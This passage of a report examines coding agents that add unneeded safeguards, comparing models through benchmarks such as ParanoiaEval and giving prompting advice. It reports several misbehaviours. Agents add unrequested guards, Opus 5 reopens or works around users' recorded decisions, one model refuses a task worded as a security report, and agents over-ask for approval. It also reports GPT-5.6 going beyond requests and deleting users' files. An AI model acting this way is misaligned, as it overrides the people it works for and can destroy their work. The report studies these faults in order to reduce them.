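Models over-edit even when the prompt doesn't ask for robustness, so prompts aren't the only cause. Zhu and colleagues measured the average excess of 0.195 with a basic prompt that described the model as a Python expert and asked it to fix and complete the function without altering its signature or documentation. They sent these requests directly to the models, so no coding harness could have added other instructions.

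### An experiment to separate the causes

The studies above mostly change one thing at a time and measure edits of every kind. An experiment that could separate the causes would use the same tasks throughout and count unneeded safeguards specifically. It would need a change to match each explanation:

| Explanation | What the researchers change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Train two copies of a model, one for passing tests and one with an added charge for unneeded code | The second copy adds fewer safeguards |
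| Habit of making changes | Tell the agent that a small change, or none, can be a complete answer | The agent adds fewer safeguards although it knows no more about the code |
| Missing context | Supply the calling code and the reasons for existing constraints | Safeguards disappear where the new facts rule them out |
| Local repair | Show the same mistake through a crash in a different function | The guard moves with the crash |
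| Early error handling | Make the agent run the main path before it writes any handlers | Fewer handlers cover failures that never occur |
| Prompts | Remove general requests for robustness | The agent adds fewer safeguards |

The last five changes can each be on or off, which gives 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations. Testing every combination on 200 tasks would take 6,400 runs for each copy of the model. Each change would be on in 3,200 runs and off in the other 3,200. If about 20% of runs contained an unneeded safeguard, and the runs were independent, the experiment could measure the effect of each change to within about two percentage points.

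Testing the combinations matters because the causes may interact. For example, training might teach a model to add guards only when it lacks information. Supplying the calling code would then help the copy trained on tests alone much more than the other copy, and a study of only one cause could miss this.

Some of the tasks should require a safeguard that the agent could easily leave out. Otherwise, a change that made the agent write less would look like a success even if it also removed checks like the one for yesterday's file. Outside researchers could run the whole experiment on open models of the size that Zhan and colleagues trained, but only the companies that own the leading closed models could repeat the training on those models.

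## How models and harnesses compare

Coding models differ widely in how much unnecessary defensive work they do, and the most capable ones are not the most restrained. The best evidence comes from ParanoiaEval, Luo and colleagues' benchmark of paired tasks, which covers eight models, the latest from July 2026. For newer models, most evidence comes from tests of related faults, such as unrequested features and repetitive code, and from developers' impressions.

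### How ParanoiaEval works

The 200 pairs of tasks come from 50 open-source projects, 34 in Python and 16 in Go. One task in each pair includes a fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, and the other leaves it out or reverses it. In 111 pairs the fact is a sentence in the user's instruction, and in the other 89 it is something in the repository, such as the continuous integration folder.

The fact always describes a situation, such as "this is the final version", rather than giving an instruction, such as "do not add checks", so the agent has to work out what follows from it. To keep agents from relying on memory or on a project's own advice, Luo and colleagues used a version of every project newer than the models' training data and removed any instruction files written for coding assistants.

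Four Claude models ran in Claude Code and four GPT models ran in Codex, all at high reasoning effort. Each model attempted every task three times:

```
200 pairs × 2 tasks × 8 models × 3 attempts = 9,600 runs
```

Two figures summarise how each model behaved. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the agent took the unneeded precaution even though the task included the fact. Evidence responsiveness is the proportion by which the fact reduced the precaution:

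```
evidence responsiveness = 1 − (rate with the fact / rate without the fact)
```

Claude Opus 5, for example, took the precaution in 58.7% of runs with the fact and 78.7% of runs without it. Its responsiveness is 1 − 58.7/78.7, or 25.4%, so the fact prevented about a quarter of the precautions. Responsiveness would be 0% if the fact made no difference and 100% if the model never took the precaution when given the fact.

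### Results for the eight models

| Model | Tasks completed | Took the precaution without the fact | Violation rate | Evidence responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 78.7% | 58.7% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 45.2% | 25.5% | 43.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 45.5% | 22.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 52.5% | 21.0% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.8% | 41.0% | 19.2% | 53.1% |
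| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.5% | 42.7% | 18.2% | 57.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.3% | 51.3% | 17.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 30.0% | 11.2% | 62.6% |

Opus 5 has more than twice the violation rate of any other model. Most of the differences among the other models are small. Sol's rate varied between 18.0% and 23.5% across the three attempts and Luna's between 16.0% and 21.5%, so the order of the three GPT-5.6 models means little.

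A model can have a low violation rate because it seldom takes precautions or because it leaves them out when something rules them out, and the second figure helps tell these apart. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest rate mainly because it seldom takes precautions. Haiku 4.5 takes them in half of its runs when nothing rules them out, but drops about two-thirds of them when something does. Haiku 4.5 therefore makes better use of the evidence, although Sonnet 4.6 leaves fewer unneeded precautions to delete.

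Newer models aren't consistently better or worse. Sonnet 5 violated the evidence twice as often as Sonnet 4.6, while all three GPT-5.6 models did so less often than GPT-5.5.

Success at the tasks doesn't predict restraint either. The rank correlation between task completion and violation rate is 0.55, which would mean that more successful models tend to do more unnecessary work, but with only eight models this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.17). Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem, because 92.7% of the runs with a violation still completed the task. Running time is also a poor guide. Sol averaged about three and a half minutes a run and Opus 5 about one and a half, but Opus 5 had almost three times Sol's violation rate.

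### A stated limit helps more than a fact in the repository

The size of the reduction depends heavily on why the precaution is unnecessary. These are averages over the eight models:

| Why the precaution is unnecessary | Rate without the fact | Rate with the fact | Evidence responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure cannot occur | 39.2% | 30.2% | 21.3% |
| Someone else handles it | 21.8% | 20.9% | 7.9% |
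| The user has set a limit | 78.5% | 26.4% | 67.4% |
| The user has accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

(The last column averages the models' own scores, so it differs slightly from what the two rates would give.)

When users said how much checking they wanted, the agents usually did no more than that. When users set no limit, the agents exceeded that amount in more than three-quarters of runs. All eight models exceeded it less often when given a limit, and for one of them the difference was 68.7 percentage points. By contrast, agents did checking that was someone else's job about as often when that person or service existed as when it didn't. The rate was 0.9 points lower when they existed, which could be chance, and for three of the models it was higher.

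Models also differ in how they treat a user's decision. When the user had decided nothing, Opus 5 took the precaution in roughly 96% of runs and Haiku 4.5 in roughly 87%, as calculated from the published figures. When the instruction recorded a decision, Haiku's rate fell to 5.3%, but Opus 5 still reopened or worked around the decision in 70.7% of runs.

The location of the facts may also explain the gap between the first two rows and the last two. Limits and decisions are always in the instruction, which every agent reads. Most of the facts about impossible failures and other people's responsibilities are in the repository, where an agent may overlook them. Luo and colleagues point out that their design can't separate the effect of the kind of fact from the effect of its location. Separating them would take pairs with the same fact in both places, for instance a note in the instruction that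 continuous integration runs the full set of tests.

### How far to trust the scores

There were too many runs (9,600) to read by hand, so GPT-5.6 Sol judged them, with read-only access to the files. For each task, it had a card listing the required work and the precautions that the fact ruled out, along with four similar runs that people had labelled. It then checked whether each extra action would become reasonable without the fact. On 200 runs that people had labelled separately, its judgments matched theirs 96.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.93.

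GPT-5.6 Sol was therefore judging its own work and that of its competitors. To check for favouritism, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, re-judged 3,200 of the runs, 400 from each model. It found violations in 24.3% of Sol's runs, where Sol had found 23.0%, and in 60.5% of Opus 5's, where Sol had found 58.0%. The disagreement between the judges didn't vary significantly from model to model. But both judges used the same instructions and examples, so any mistake in those would affect both sets of scores.

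The harness is a more serious limitation because no Claude model ran in Codex and no GPT model ran in Claude Code. The scores therefore describe combinations such as "Opus 5 in Claude Code 2.1.273", and part of the difference between the two families may come from the instructions and tools each harness supplies. But the harness can't be the whole explanation, since the four models in Claude Code ranged from 11.2% to 58.7%.

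### What developers thought of the extra work

In the developer study described earlier, runs with unnecessary work scored 1.27 points lower than the others on a five-point scale. Each of the 20 developers had at least five years of professional experience and rated 80 runs without knowing which model produced them or what the judge had decided.

The developers objected most when an agent exceeded a limit they had been asked to imagine setting. Those runs lost 1.55 points, and 28% were acceptable without changes. They objected least to guards against impossible failures, where runs lost 1.10 points and 45% were acceptable. The amount of extra work also mattered. When an agent added something substantial, such as a new file, a backup procedure or a much broader set of tests, developers would have accepted 27% of the results. All the raters came from one region, and developers elsewhere may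 have different habits.

### What 23 models add when nobody decides

Agents also add things unrelated to risk. *Nobody asked for it* (Schipper, 2026) tested 23 models on the same three small programming tasks in TypeScript, with 266 runs across five harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Antigravity, OpenCode and Freebuff). The tasks were a service for storing bookmarks, a command-line file converter, and a library for calling an unreliable web service. Each prompt was a few sentences long and deliberately left some decisions open, such as where to store the data.

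The prompt for the bookmark service said that a bookmark has a URL, a title and optional tags. In 69 of the 83 runs of this task (83%), the agent also added a field such as `createdAt`, which records when the user saved the bookmark. Two of the newest GPT models used only the fields in the prompt.

This result concerns unrequested features rather than caution, because a creation date isn't a safeguard. The two are related, because in both cases an agent fills a gap in the request with what such programs usually contain. But a model could leave out the date and still wrap every database call in an exception handler, or add the date without the handlers. Retries in the third task aren't excessive, since the prompt describes the service as unreliable.

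Schipper took precautions that would be useful in similar tests. Schipper started each run in an empty directory, with a home folder that held only a login. Without this, Claude Code loaded Schipper's email and calendar connections and Antigravity loaded other personal tools, so the results would have depended on Schipper's personal setup. Schipper also checked the records of each run to confirm which model had answered, and tried out every finished program. Some failures were caused by faults in Schipper's own test.

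Thirteen of the 23 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced a working program in every run, so success on small tasks like these no longer distinguishes the leading models. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the harnesses, because each model ran in only one harness and each harness used its own default reasoning level.

### Repetition and tangled code in recent models

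*SlopCodeBench* includes more recent models and harder tasks. An agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it in several stages. It never sees the tests, and only the code carries over between stages. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. It measures verbosity, the share of wasteful or duplicated lines, and "erosion", the extent to which a few large functions hold most of the program's complexity.

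To calculate erosion, each function first gets a "mass":

```
mass = number of independent paths × √(lines of code)
erosion = mass of functions with more than 10 paths / mass of all functions
```

Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. It also has ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, and each of those has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. The large function holds half of the total mass of 400, so erosion is 0.5. Erosion rises if every stage adds another branch to the large function.

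Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the public results page, gives these scores for recent models. A stage counts as solved here if the program passes all the tests of that stage's new requirements:

| Model | Effort | Stages solved | Cost per stage | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 32.1% | $3.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Medium | 25.5% | $1.25 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
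| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 28.1% | $2.64 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 29.1% | $0.91 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 29.1% | $1.33 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 31.6% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 29.6% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 27.6% | $4.17 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 27.6% | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

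GPT-6 Astra solved about as many stages as GPT-5.6 Sol with less than half the verbosity. Its verbosity score of 0.16 was below the average of 0.19 that *SlopCodeBench* found for 473 open-source Python projects. But every model in the table, including GPT-6 Astra, had erosion well above those projects' average of 0.34.

These scores are a weak measure of caution. A few of the wasteful patterns involve checks, such as a long chain of type tests, but others are matters of style, such as finding the smaller of two numbers by hand. An agent could put 70 lines of unneeded validation into several short, tidy functions without raising either score by much. A program that has to handle many options can also score high without being overcautious, because its functions will have many paths.

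Code reviewers' standards come closer to the developer's complaint. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports two scores for each model. The "basic" score counts solutions that pass the tests, and the "tasteful" score also takes account of bloat and how well the code fits the project's practices. Claude Opus 5 passed the tests in 59 of the 95 tasks (62.1%), more than any other model, but 33 of its solutions (34.7% of tasks) also met the tasteful standard. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also had 33 tasteful solutions each, from fewer working ones.

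So Opus 5 had more working solutions fail on quality than either competitor, which fits its high violation rate in ParanoiaEval. Unnecessary guards are only one possible reason, because the tasteful score covers every kind of bloat. Ehrenberg averaged the scores of two judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, which makes bias towards one company less likely.

### Reasoning effort

Most harnesses let the user choose how much a model reasons before it acts. The *SlopCode Bench* results suggest that more reasoning can reduce verbosity and erosion, even though it could also lead a model to imagine more failures and guard against them. When Opus 5.5 went from medium to extra-high effort in the same version of Claude Code, its verbosity fell from 0.35 to 0.24 and its erosion from 0.70 to 0.50. The cost per stage quadrupled, and the model solved four fewer stages out of 196, which could easily be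 chance.

Verbosity also fell for the two GPT models that the table lists at two effort settings, slightly for GPT-6 Sol and by more for GPT-6 Astra. But the share of duplicated lines rose for both, from 2.5% to 20.3% for GPT-6 Sol. The two Astra runs used different versions of Codex, so effort may not be the only cause of the changes in Astra's scores.

It is still unclear whether higher effort leads to more unneeded safeguards. Luo and colleagues used only one effort setting, and earlier experiments on needless edits found no consistent effect. Lowering the effort can save money, but it may not make an agent less cautious.

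The settings can also change without notice. For the first few days after its release, GPT-5.6 Sol ran one level higher than users had selected, according to *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, thezvi's collection of early reactions to the model. Tests from those days may have run at a higher setting than the one reported.

### The same model in different harnesses

Snorkel AI also lists three open models that ran in more than one harness. The core tests in this table cover only the main requirements of each stage:

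| Model | Harness | Stages passing core tests | Cost per stage | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi CLI | 39.8% | $0.33 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OpenCode | 31.6% | $0.53 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Claude Code | 29.6% | $1.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| GLM 5.1 | Claude Code | 40.3% | $1.47 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenCode | 20.4% | $0.59 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Claude Code | 28.1% | $0.34 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
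| MiniMax M2.7 | OpenCode | 21.9% | $0.27 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The harness made a large difference to success and cost. GLM 5.1 passed the core tests twice as often in Claude Code as in OpenCode, and Kimi K2.5 cost three times as much in Claude Code as in its maker's own harness. But erosion and verbosity barely changed with the harness, so for these models, both seem to come from the model itself.

The models are older and weaker than the current leaders, and the effort settings weren't always the same, since OpenCode ran Kimi and MiniMax without one. Harnesses may also matter more for other kinds of caution. An agent's standing instructions partly determine how often it reruns tests or asks for confirmation, and permissions strongly influenced the unauthorised actions that Qu and colleagues studied. A developer who finds surplus guards in the code therefore has more reason to try another model,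 but changing the harness may be enough to reduce repeated questions.

### Going beyond what the user asked

In tests of misaligned behaviour in agentic coding, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, sometimes by doing or trying to do things they hadn't requested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI adds that such behaviour remains rare in absolute terms.

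In ParanoiaEval, the same three models did slightly better than GPT-5.5. The results concern different faults, so they don't conflict. A model that took fewer precautions of every kind would add fewer unneeded backups and also be more likely to delete a file without asking.

OpenAI deployed earlier models with extra prompts to keep them from overwriting users' changes. It trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without such prompts, so that the model could work more independently. Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but matched it when the measure also required the model to finish the task.

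### Developers' impressions of Sol and Fable

The reactions that thezvi collected in July 2026 mostly compare GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Claude Fable in Claude Code. They are impressions from people who chose to comment within days of the release, and they contradict one another:

- One developer called Sol "more focused than Fable" and less inclined to do everything at once.
- Another found it perhaps too active, and didn't want it "to silently bundle in five unrelated bugfixes".
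- A third complained that it kept stopping and needed repeated prompting, and that it ignored the project's instruction to save its work regularly.
- Two reported that it had deleted files they wanted, in one case almost everything on the computer.

Thezvi considered both models excellent but trusted Fable more to work unsupervised. These accounts may all be accurate, since the developers had different tasks, instructions and expectations. They are useful for deciding what to look for in a trial, but not for establishing which model is more cautious.

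Gabriel Orlanski, who leads SlopCodeBench, compared programs that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex wrote for an earlier version of the benchmark. Orlanski concluded that Codex tended to write invariants into the code and make the program stop when they failed, while Opus tended to preserve existing behaviour and "return something".

In one problem, a backup program had to start checking that each job had a destination. Codex applied the check to every job, including older ones that had never needed a destination, and broke 28 tests from earlier stages. Opus kept the old jobs working but left out the required check.

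The roles were reversed in a second problem, where a server had to accept files containing a single value, such as a number. Opus's code rejected these files because its type check was too strict, whereas Codex's saved them correctly. Opus passed seven fewer tests at that stage, and the gap lasted for two more stages because the agent kept building on the same check. A general description of a model's style is therefore a weak guide to how it will write a particular function. Both models are also several generations old.

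The evidence on their successors is fragmentary. A benchmark from the web framework project Ruby on Rails (2026) included a task worded like a report from a security test. Claude Fable 5 failed all three attempts at it, while Fable 5.1 fixed every problem in the report. This suggests that Fable 5.1 mistakenly refuses less often, but the result rests on three attempts and does not show whether the model adds fewer unnecessary guards. None of the comparisons in this section includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

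### Running a small comparison on your own code

A published score may not carry over to a team's own project, and models change faster than benchmarks do, but a single developer can run a small test. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) added to a repository one approved trick for passing a test, then ran Claude Code on the repository 200 times. No run copied or removed the trick.

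Teams can build a benchmark from their own past code changes. Superconductor's *GPT-5.6 lost our coding benchmark. We switched to it anyway* describes one made from changes that the company had accepted and considered good. Agents received a description of each change but not the solution. Fable 5 produced the best code, but the team adopted GPT-5.6 Sol because it was faster. Superconductor offers these models in its own product, so its ranking is less useful to others than its method.

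To measure caution, a team can adapt the paired design of ParanoiaEval:

1. Choose about 20 small tasks from the project's history. For each, name one precaution and one fact that decides whether the program needs it.
2. Write two versions of the task that differ only in that fact. In one, the precaution is unnecessary. In the other, it is essential.
3. Before running anything, write down what counts as taking the precaution.
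4. Run each version three times in a fresh copy of the project, with the same harness version, effort and instructions, and without anyone's personal settings.
5. Ask someone who doesn't know which model or setting produced a result to record whether the precaution is there and whether it works.

One version of the instruction for the nightly-file script could state that only the scheduler starts loads. The other could state that staff often start loads by hand while the scheduled load is running. The precaution is a lock, which the team can test by starting two loads at once.

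The second step goes further than ParanoiaEval, where the precaution is often only reasonable when the fact is absent. Making it essential lets the team count missing safeguards as well as surplus ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that two models each complete 60 runs of each version:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Added the safeguard when unnecessary | 30 of 60 (50%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
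| Added the safeguard when essential | 54 of 60 (90%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Evidence responsiveness | 44% | 67% |
| Left out an essential safeguard | 6 of 60 (10%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

Model B has a lower violation rate and higher responsiveness, so it would score better on both of ParanoiaEval's measures. But it leaves out more than half of the safeguards the program needs. Most teams would prefer model A and delete the code they don't want.

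A comparison of models has to keep everything else the same, including what people say to the model along the way. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark*, all the models started from the same prompt and codebase but then received different follow-up instructions, and one carried out a plan that another had written. Every acknowledges this as a source of variation, and a difference in the results may come from the person's replies rather than the model. Giving the same reply to any question avoids this problem. Schipper always replied that the model should choose whatever seemed best and build it.

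Running two models three times on both members of 20 pairs takes 240 runs. At about $1 per run, roughly what a *SlopCodeBench* stage cost with Opus 5.5 at medium effort, the total is about $240, plus the time to read the results.

A test with 20 pairs can detect only large differences. ParanoiaEval used 200 pairs, and its estimate of the fact's effect on a single model had a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With 20 pairs, the margin would be about √10 times as wide, or 22 points. A test that small could confirm an effect like the 52-point drop when users set a limit, but it couldn't distinguish a model that adds needless safeguards in 18% of runs from one that does so in 21%. Adding pairs improves precision more than repeating the same pairs, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar results.

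## Stating the threat model and other instructions

Most developers can't retrain a model, but they can tell it which dangers a program faces. For a coding agent, a threat model can be a note of a few sentences that answers seven questions:

1. Who runs the code, and how often?
2. Where does its data come from?
3. What does the rest of the system guarantee?
4. Which checks do other people or programs already perform?
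5. Which failures would do real damage?
6. Which failures has the owner accepted?
7. How much testing is enough?

The answers about users, data and guarantees show which failures can occur, and the answer about other checks shows which of those failures somebody already handles. The remaining answers specify where the agent should put its effort and when it should stop.

### A threat model for the nightly file

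The team could have put this note in its request for the nightly script:

```
Who runs it: The scheduler starts one load a night. We rerun a load by
  hand only after it has stopped, so two loads never overlap.
Data: Our own export job writes the file. It has one format and feeds
  one table.
Guarantees: Every row has an export date. The load replaces the table
  in a single transaction.
Other checks: If the script stops with an error, the scheduler emails
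  us and we rerun it, so let errors stop it. One log line with the
  export date and row count is enough.
Must not happen: Old orders in the morning report. The export job
  sometimes stops early and leaves yesterday's file in place, so stop
  with an error if the export date isn't the expected one.
Accepted: The report may be late. Someone could tamper with the file
  on our server.
Testing: Four tests are enough: a normal load, a second load, an
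  unreadable row and yesterday's file. Run only these.
```

Most of its sentences make part of the delivered script unnecessary:

| Sentence | What it makes unnecessary |
|---|---|
| Two loads never overlap | The lock |
| The load is a single transaction | The atomic writes (40 lines together with the lock) |
| Our own export job writes the file | Schema validation (70 lines) |
| The file has one format and feeds one table | Configuration and legacy support (50 lines) |
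| The scheduler emails us and we rerun the load | The retries |
| The report may be late | The fallback to an archived file (45 lines together with the retries) |
| Someone could tamper with the file | Hash and manifest checks (60 lines) |
| One log line is enough | 19 of the 20 lines of logging |
| Four tests are enough | 35 of the 38 tests |

These sentences rule out 284 of the 285 surplus lines. The sentences about the export date and yesterday's file instead call for the three-line date check and its test. Without that information, the agent could not have known that the export job sometimes fails.

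Luo and colleagues found that stated limits and recorded decisions worked best, while agents barely responded to the fact that someone else does the checking. The note adds "so let errors stop it" because putting that fact in the request and spelling out its consequence may help, although Luo and colleagues didn't test this.

Each sentence in the note also has to be true. An agent can draft the note from the code, but a person who knows the system should correct it, and only someone with the authority to accept a risk should write the "Accepted" line.

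### Facts or prohibitions

A shorter alternative is to forbid the unwanted code, for example with "no null checks". A prohibition requires no explanation of the system, and a reviewer can quickly see whether the agent followed it. But it covers every value in the program. If the team adds a web form for correcting orders, people can leave fields empty, so the program needs a check that the rule forbids. The sentence "Our own export job writes the file" doesn't apply to the form, so the agent can still check what people type.

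Anthropic recommends giving Claude the reason for an instruction. Its example explains a ban on ellipses by saying that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. Claude can then apply the reason to other cases. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. About a quarter contained instructions for agents, and 74% of those instructions gave no reason.

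Luo and colleagues' benchmark tested only facts, so it can't show whether facts work better than prohibitions. But their catalogue includes agents that turned one narrow exclusion into several broader restrictions.

A developer can also combine a prohibition with its reason, as in "Don't check for missing customer names, because the database rejects records without one." The reason limits the prohibition to customer names in that database.

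### Occam's razor and other appeals to simplicity

A user of r/codex, a Reddit forum, wrote a prompt to stop GPT-5.6 Sol from over-engineering. It is based on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the explanation that makes the fewest assumptions. Tabbit's *Give Codex an Occam rule against over-engineering* reproduces the prompt and the replies. Under the prompt, the agent should choose the simplest design that meets "current, demonstrated requirements" and must not add extra layers, settings or dependencies for hypothetical future needs. Before adding code, it should consider deleting, merging or reusing what exists.

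The prompt requires no knowledge of the project, and it covers needless abstractions as well as needless guards. However, the only evidence that it works is testimonial. The post doesn't compare results with and without the prompt, and Tabbit hasn't tested it. The poster also found that the prompt failed when it was only in the project's instruction file and worked when the request explicitly told Codex to apply Occam's razor.

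Other users disagreed about its value. One had seen "keep it simple" produce giant single-file programs, which agents then struggled to change because every edit involved so much unrelated code. Another had no problem with Sol on a mostly clean setup and blamed users who install hundreds of add-ons with repetitive or conflicting advice.

Controlled tests support related instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that asking models to preserve existing code made their edits smaller and reduced the complexity they added by 26.6%. In *Self-Evolving Coding Rules for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a set of rules shortened the average program from 1,040.6 characters to 454.1. The section on brevity saved 61.6 characters, more than the average section in any other category, while removing the sections on process made the programs slightly shorter. That test used only 40 tasks and an old model, GPT-4.1-mini,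 and it measured length rather than safeguards.

Asking the agent to keep the nightly script simple could remove all 285 surplus lines and still leave the team with old figures. The simplest program that loads a file has no date check, and nobody has told the agent that the export job fails, so it has no reason to add one.

### Failing early and visibly

Another option is a rule about what the program should do when something goes wrong:

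```
If something the program relies on is missing or wrong, stop with an
error that names it. Don't substitute a default value. Catch an
exception only where the program can do something useful about it.
```

This would remove the most harmful addition to the nightly script, the fallback to an archived file. It also exposes failures that the developer didn't foresee. OpenAI's ban on "success-shaped fallbacks" in its prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex has the same purpose.

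But the rule doesn't limit the number of checks. Seventy lines of schema validation satisfy it if each check stops the program with a clear error. It also doesn't catch yesterday's file, since nothing in that file is missing or malformed. In some programs, stopping is the wrong response. A web server shouldn't shut down because one visitor sent a bad request.

The evidence here also comes from personal accounts, and it is mixed. Such instructions only partly helped the developer mentioned earlier who wanted the program to crash when configuration entries were missing.

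### Types that make a check redundant

A developer can also build some of the guarantees into the code. This function turns one row of the nightly file into an `Order`:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Order:
    order_id: int
    cents: int
    export_date: date

def read_order(row: dict[str, str]) -> Order:
    return Order(int(row["order_id"]), int(row["cents"]),
                 date.fromisoformat(row["export_date"]))
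```

Only `read_order` handles raw text, and it raises an error if a column is missing or a price isn't a number. Every later function receives a complete `Order`, and a type checker reports code that creates one with a missing price. *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check* recommends increasingly strict typing because it lets readers rely on the state of the program and makes further checks redundant. This is one programmer's advice and isn't based on measurements.

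A tool checks the types every time, which is their advantage over a written instruction. But Python ignores these declarations while the program runs, so the conversions in `read_order` are essential. The declarations also don't establish that the date is today's. An agent may still add a check that the types make redundant, but some type checkers can flag a test whose result is always the same, so the team can have the tool reject it.

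| Approach | Main advantage | Main weakness | Evidence on unneeded safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the situation | Separates needed safeguards from unneeded ones | Someone has to know the facts and keep them current | Controlled tests by Luo and colleagues |
| Prohibitions | Short and easy to check | Can forbid needed guards | Anthropic's advice, without figures |
| Appeal to simplicity | Suits any project | Doesn't reveal a missing safeguard | Testimonials, plus controlled tests of edit size |
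| Failing early | Exposes unforeseen failures | Allows any number of checks | Testimonials |
| Strict types | A tool enforces them | Cover only what a type can express | A programmer's advice |

### What Anthropic and OpenAI recommend

In three of the four parts of its sample text against overeagerness, Anthropic tells Claude not to tidy the code around a bug fix, not to add comments or type annotations to code it didn't change, and not to create helpers for one-time operations. The fourth part, on defensive code, includes the sentence "Trust internal code and framework guarantees." An agent can follow this only if it knows what the guarantees are, so the text works best alongside a threat model.

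Anthropic gives no figures for the effect of this text. It mentions Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and advises developers to assume that a technique that mentions a specific model was measured on that model, and to test the technique before using it with another.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* offers nearly the same wording for work at higher effort. It also rules out feature flags (switches that turn new behaviour on or off) and compatibility code when the agent could just change the program. Fable 5 occasionally makes backup branches in version control that nobody requested, so Anthropic recommends stating what the model should and shouldn't do. Short instructions are usually enough. For example, a short request to be concise works as well as a list of every habit to avoid.

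OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* does provide numbers, but for shorter prompts in general. In a sample of internal coding-agent runs, leaner system prompts (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) had these effects:

| Measure | Change with leaner prompts |
|---|---|
| Evaluation score | Up roughly 10–15% |
| Total tokens | Down 41–66% |
| Cost | Down 33–67% |

OpenAI calls the ranges "directional" and expects results to vary. It doesn't report how many runs it measured or whether the agents added fewer safeguards. Part of the token saving may come from the shorter system prompt itself, because a harness typically sends the prompt again at every step. Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after a large cut to Claude Code's system prompt, but that result is also weak evidence about unneeded guards.

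A short threat model is still compatible with these results. OpenAI still tells developers to supply domain context, hard constraints and criteria for success. It advises them to state each instruction once, remove one group of instructions at a time, and rerun the same tests. Repeating "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 excessively cautious, so that it requests approval for safe steps the user already expects.

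### Where to put the text

The best place depends on how long the text will stay true:

| Text | Place |
|---|---|
| Limits and decisions for one task | The request |
| Facts about the whole project | The project's instruction file |
| A personal preference, such as failing early | The user's own instruction file |
| Rules for everyone who uses a custom harness | The system prompt |

The project's instruction file is usually called `CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code and `AGENTS.md` in Codex. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) explains that both harnesses insert this file, together with the user's own file, into a message near the start of the session. The agent sees the code later, as tool output, and models are trained to give tool output less authority than instructions. A comment at the top of the nightly script would therefore inform the agent but carry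 less weight than the same words in the request.

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) tested what happens when instructions in different places conflict. Across nine models, system prompts, project files and user requests generally overrode descriptions of tools and skills. A threat model therefore shouldn't go in a tool description.

The threat model also shouldn't be in a separate document that the agent has to find. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which agents opened a policy file in only 12 of 347 runs without a reminder. A program in its own folder can have its own `AGENTS.md` for local facts. According to *Outcome-First Prompting*, Codex joins the `AGENTS.md` files on the path from the repository root to the folder where it starts, up to a limit of 32 KiB. If the developer starts Codex in a different folder, it may not load the local file.

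Anthropic recommends keeping an instruction file that always loads short and using most of it for pitfalls that aren't obvious from the code. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) warns against repeating style rules that a linter (a tool that checks code for known problems) already enforces, because they can distract the model from more important rules.

### How reliably agents follow instructions

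A model that follows a rule might have done the same thing without it. To account for this, Huang and colleagues reran tasks with rules withheld and used the results, along with their own judgment, to identify rules that went against the models' habits. They then tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, each with 25–35 rules. The models followed 72.1–85.9% of the rules overall, but only 66.1–78.6% of those that went against their habits. Every model did worse on these rules, by 5.8 percentage points on average.

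A rule against needless guards probably conflicts with a model's habits, so a developer should expect an agent to break it fairly often. However, these figures cover many kinds of rules, and an AI judge helped decide most of the results. The highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced.

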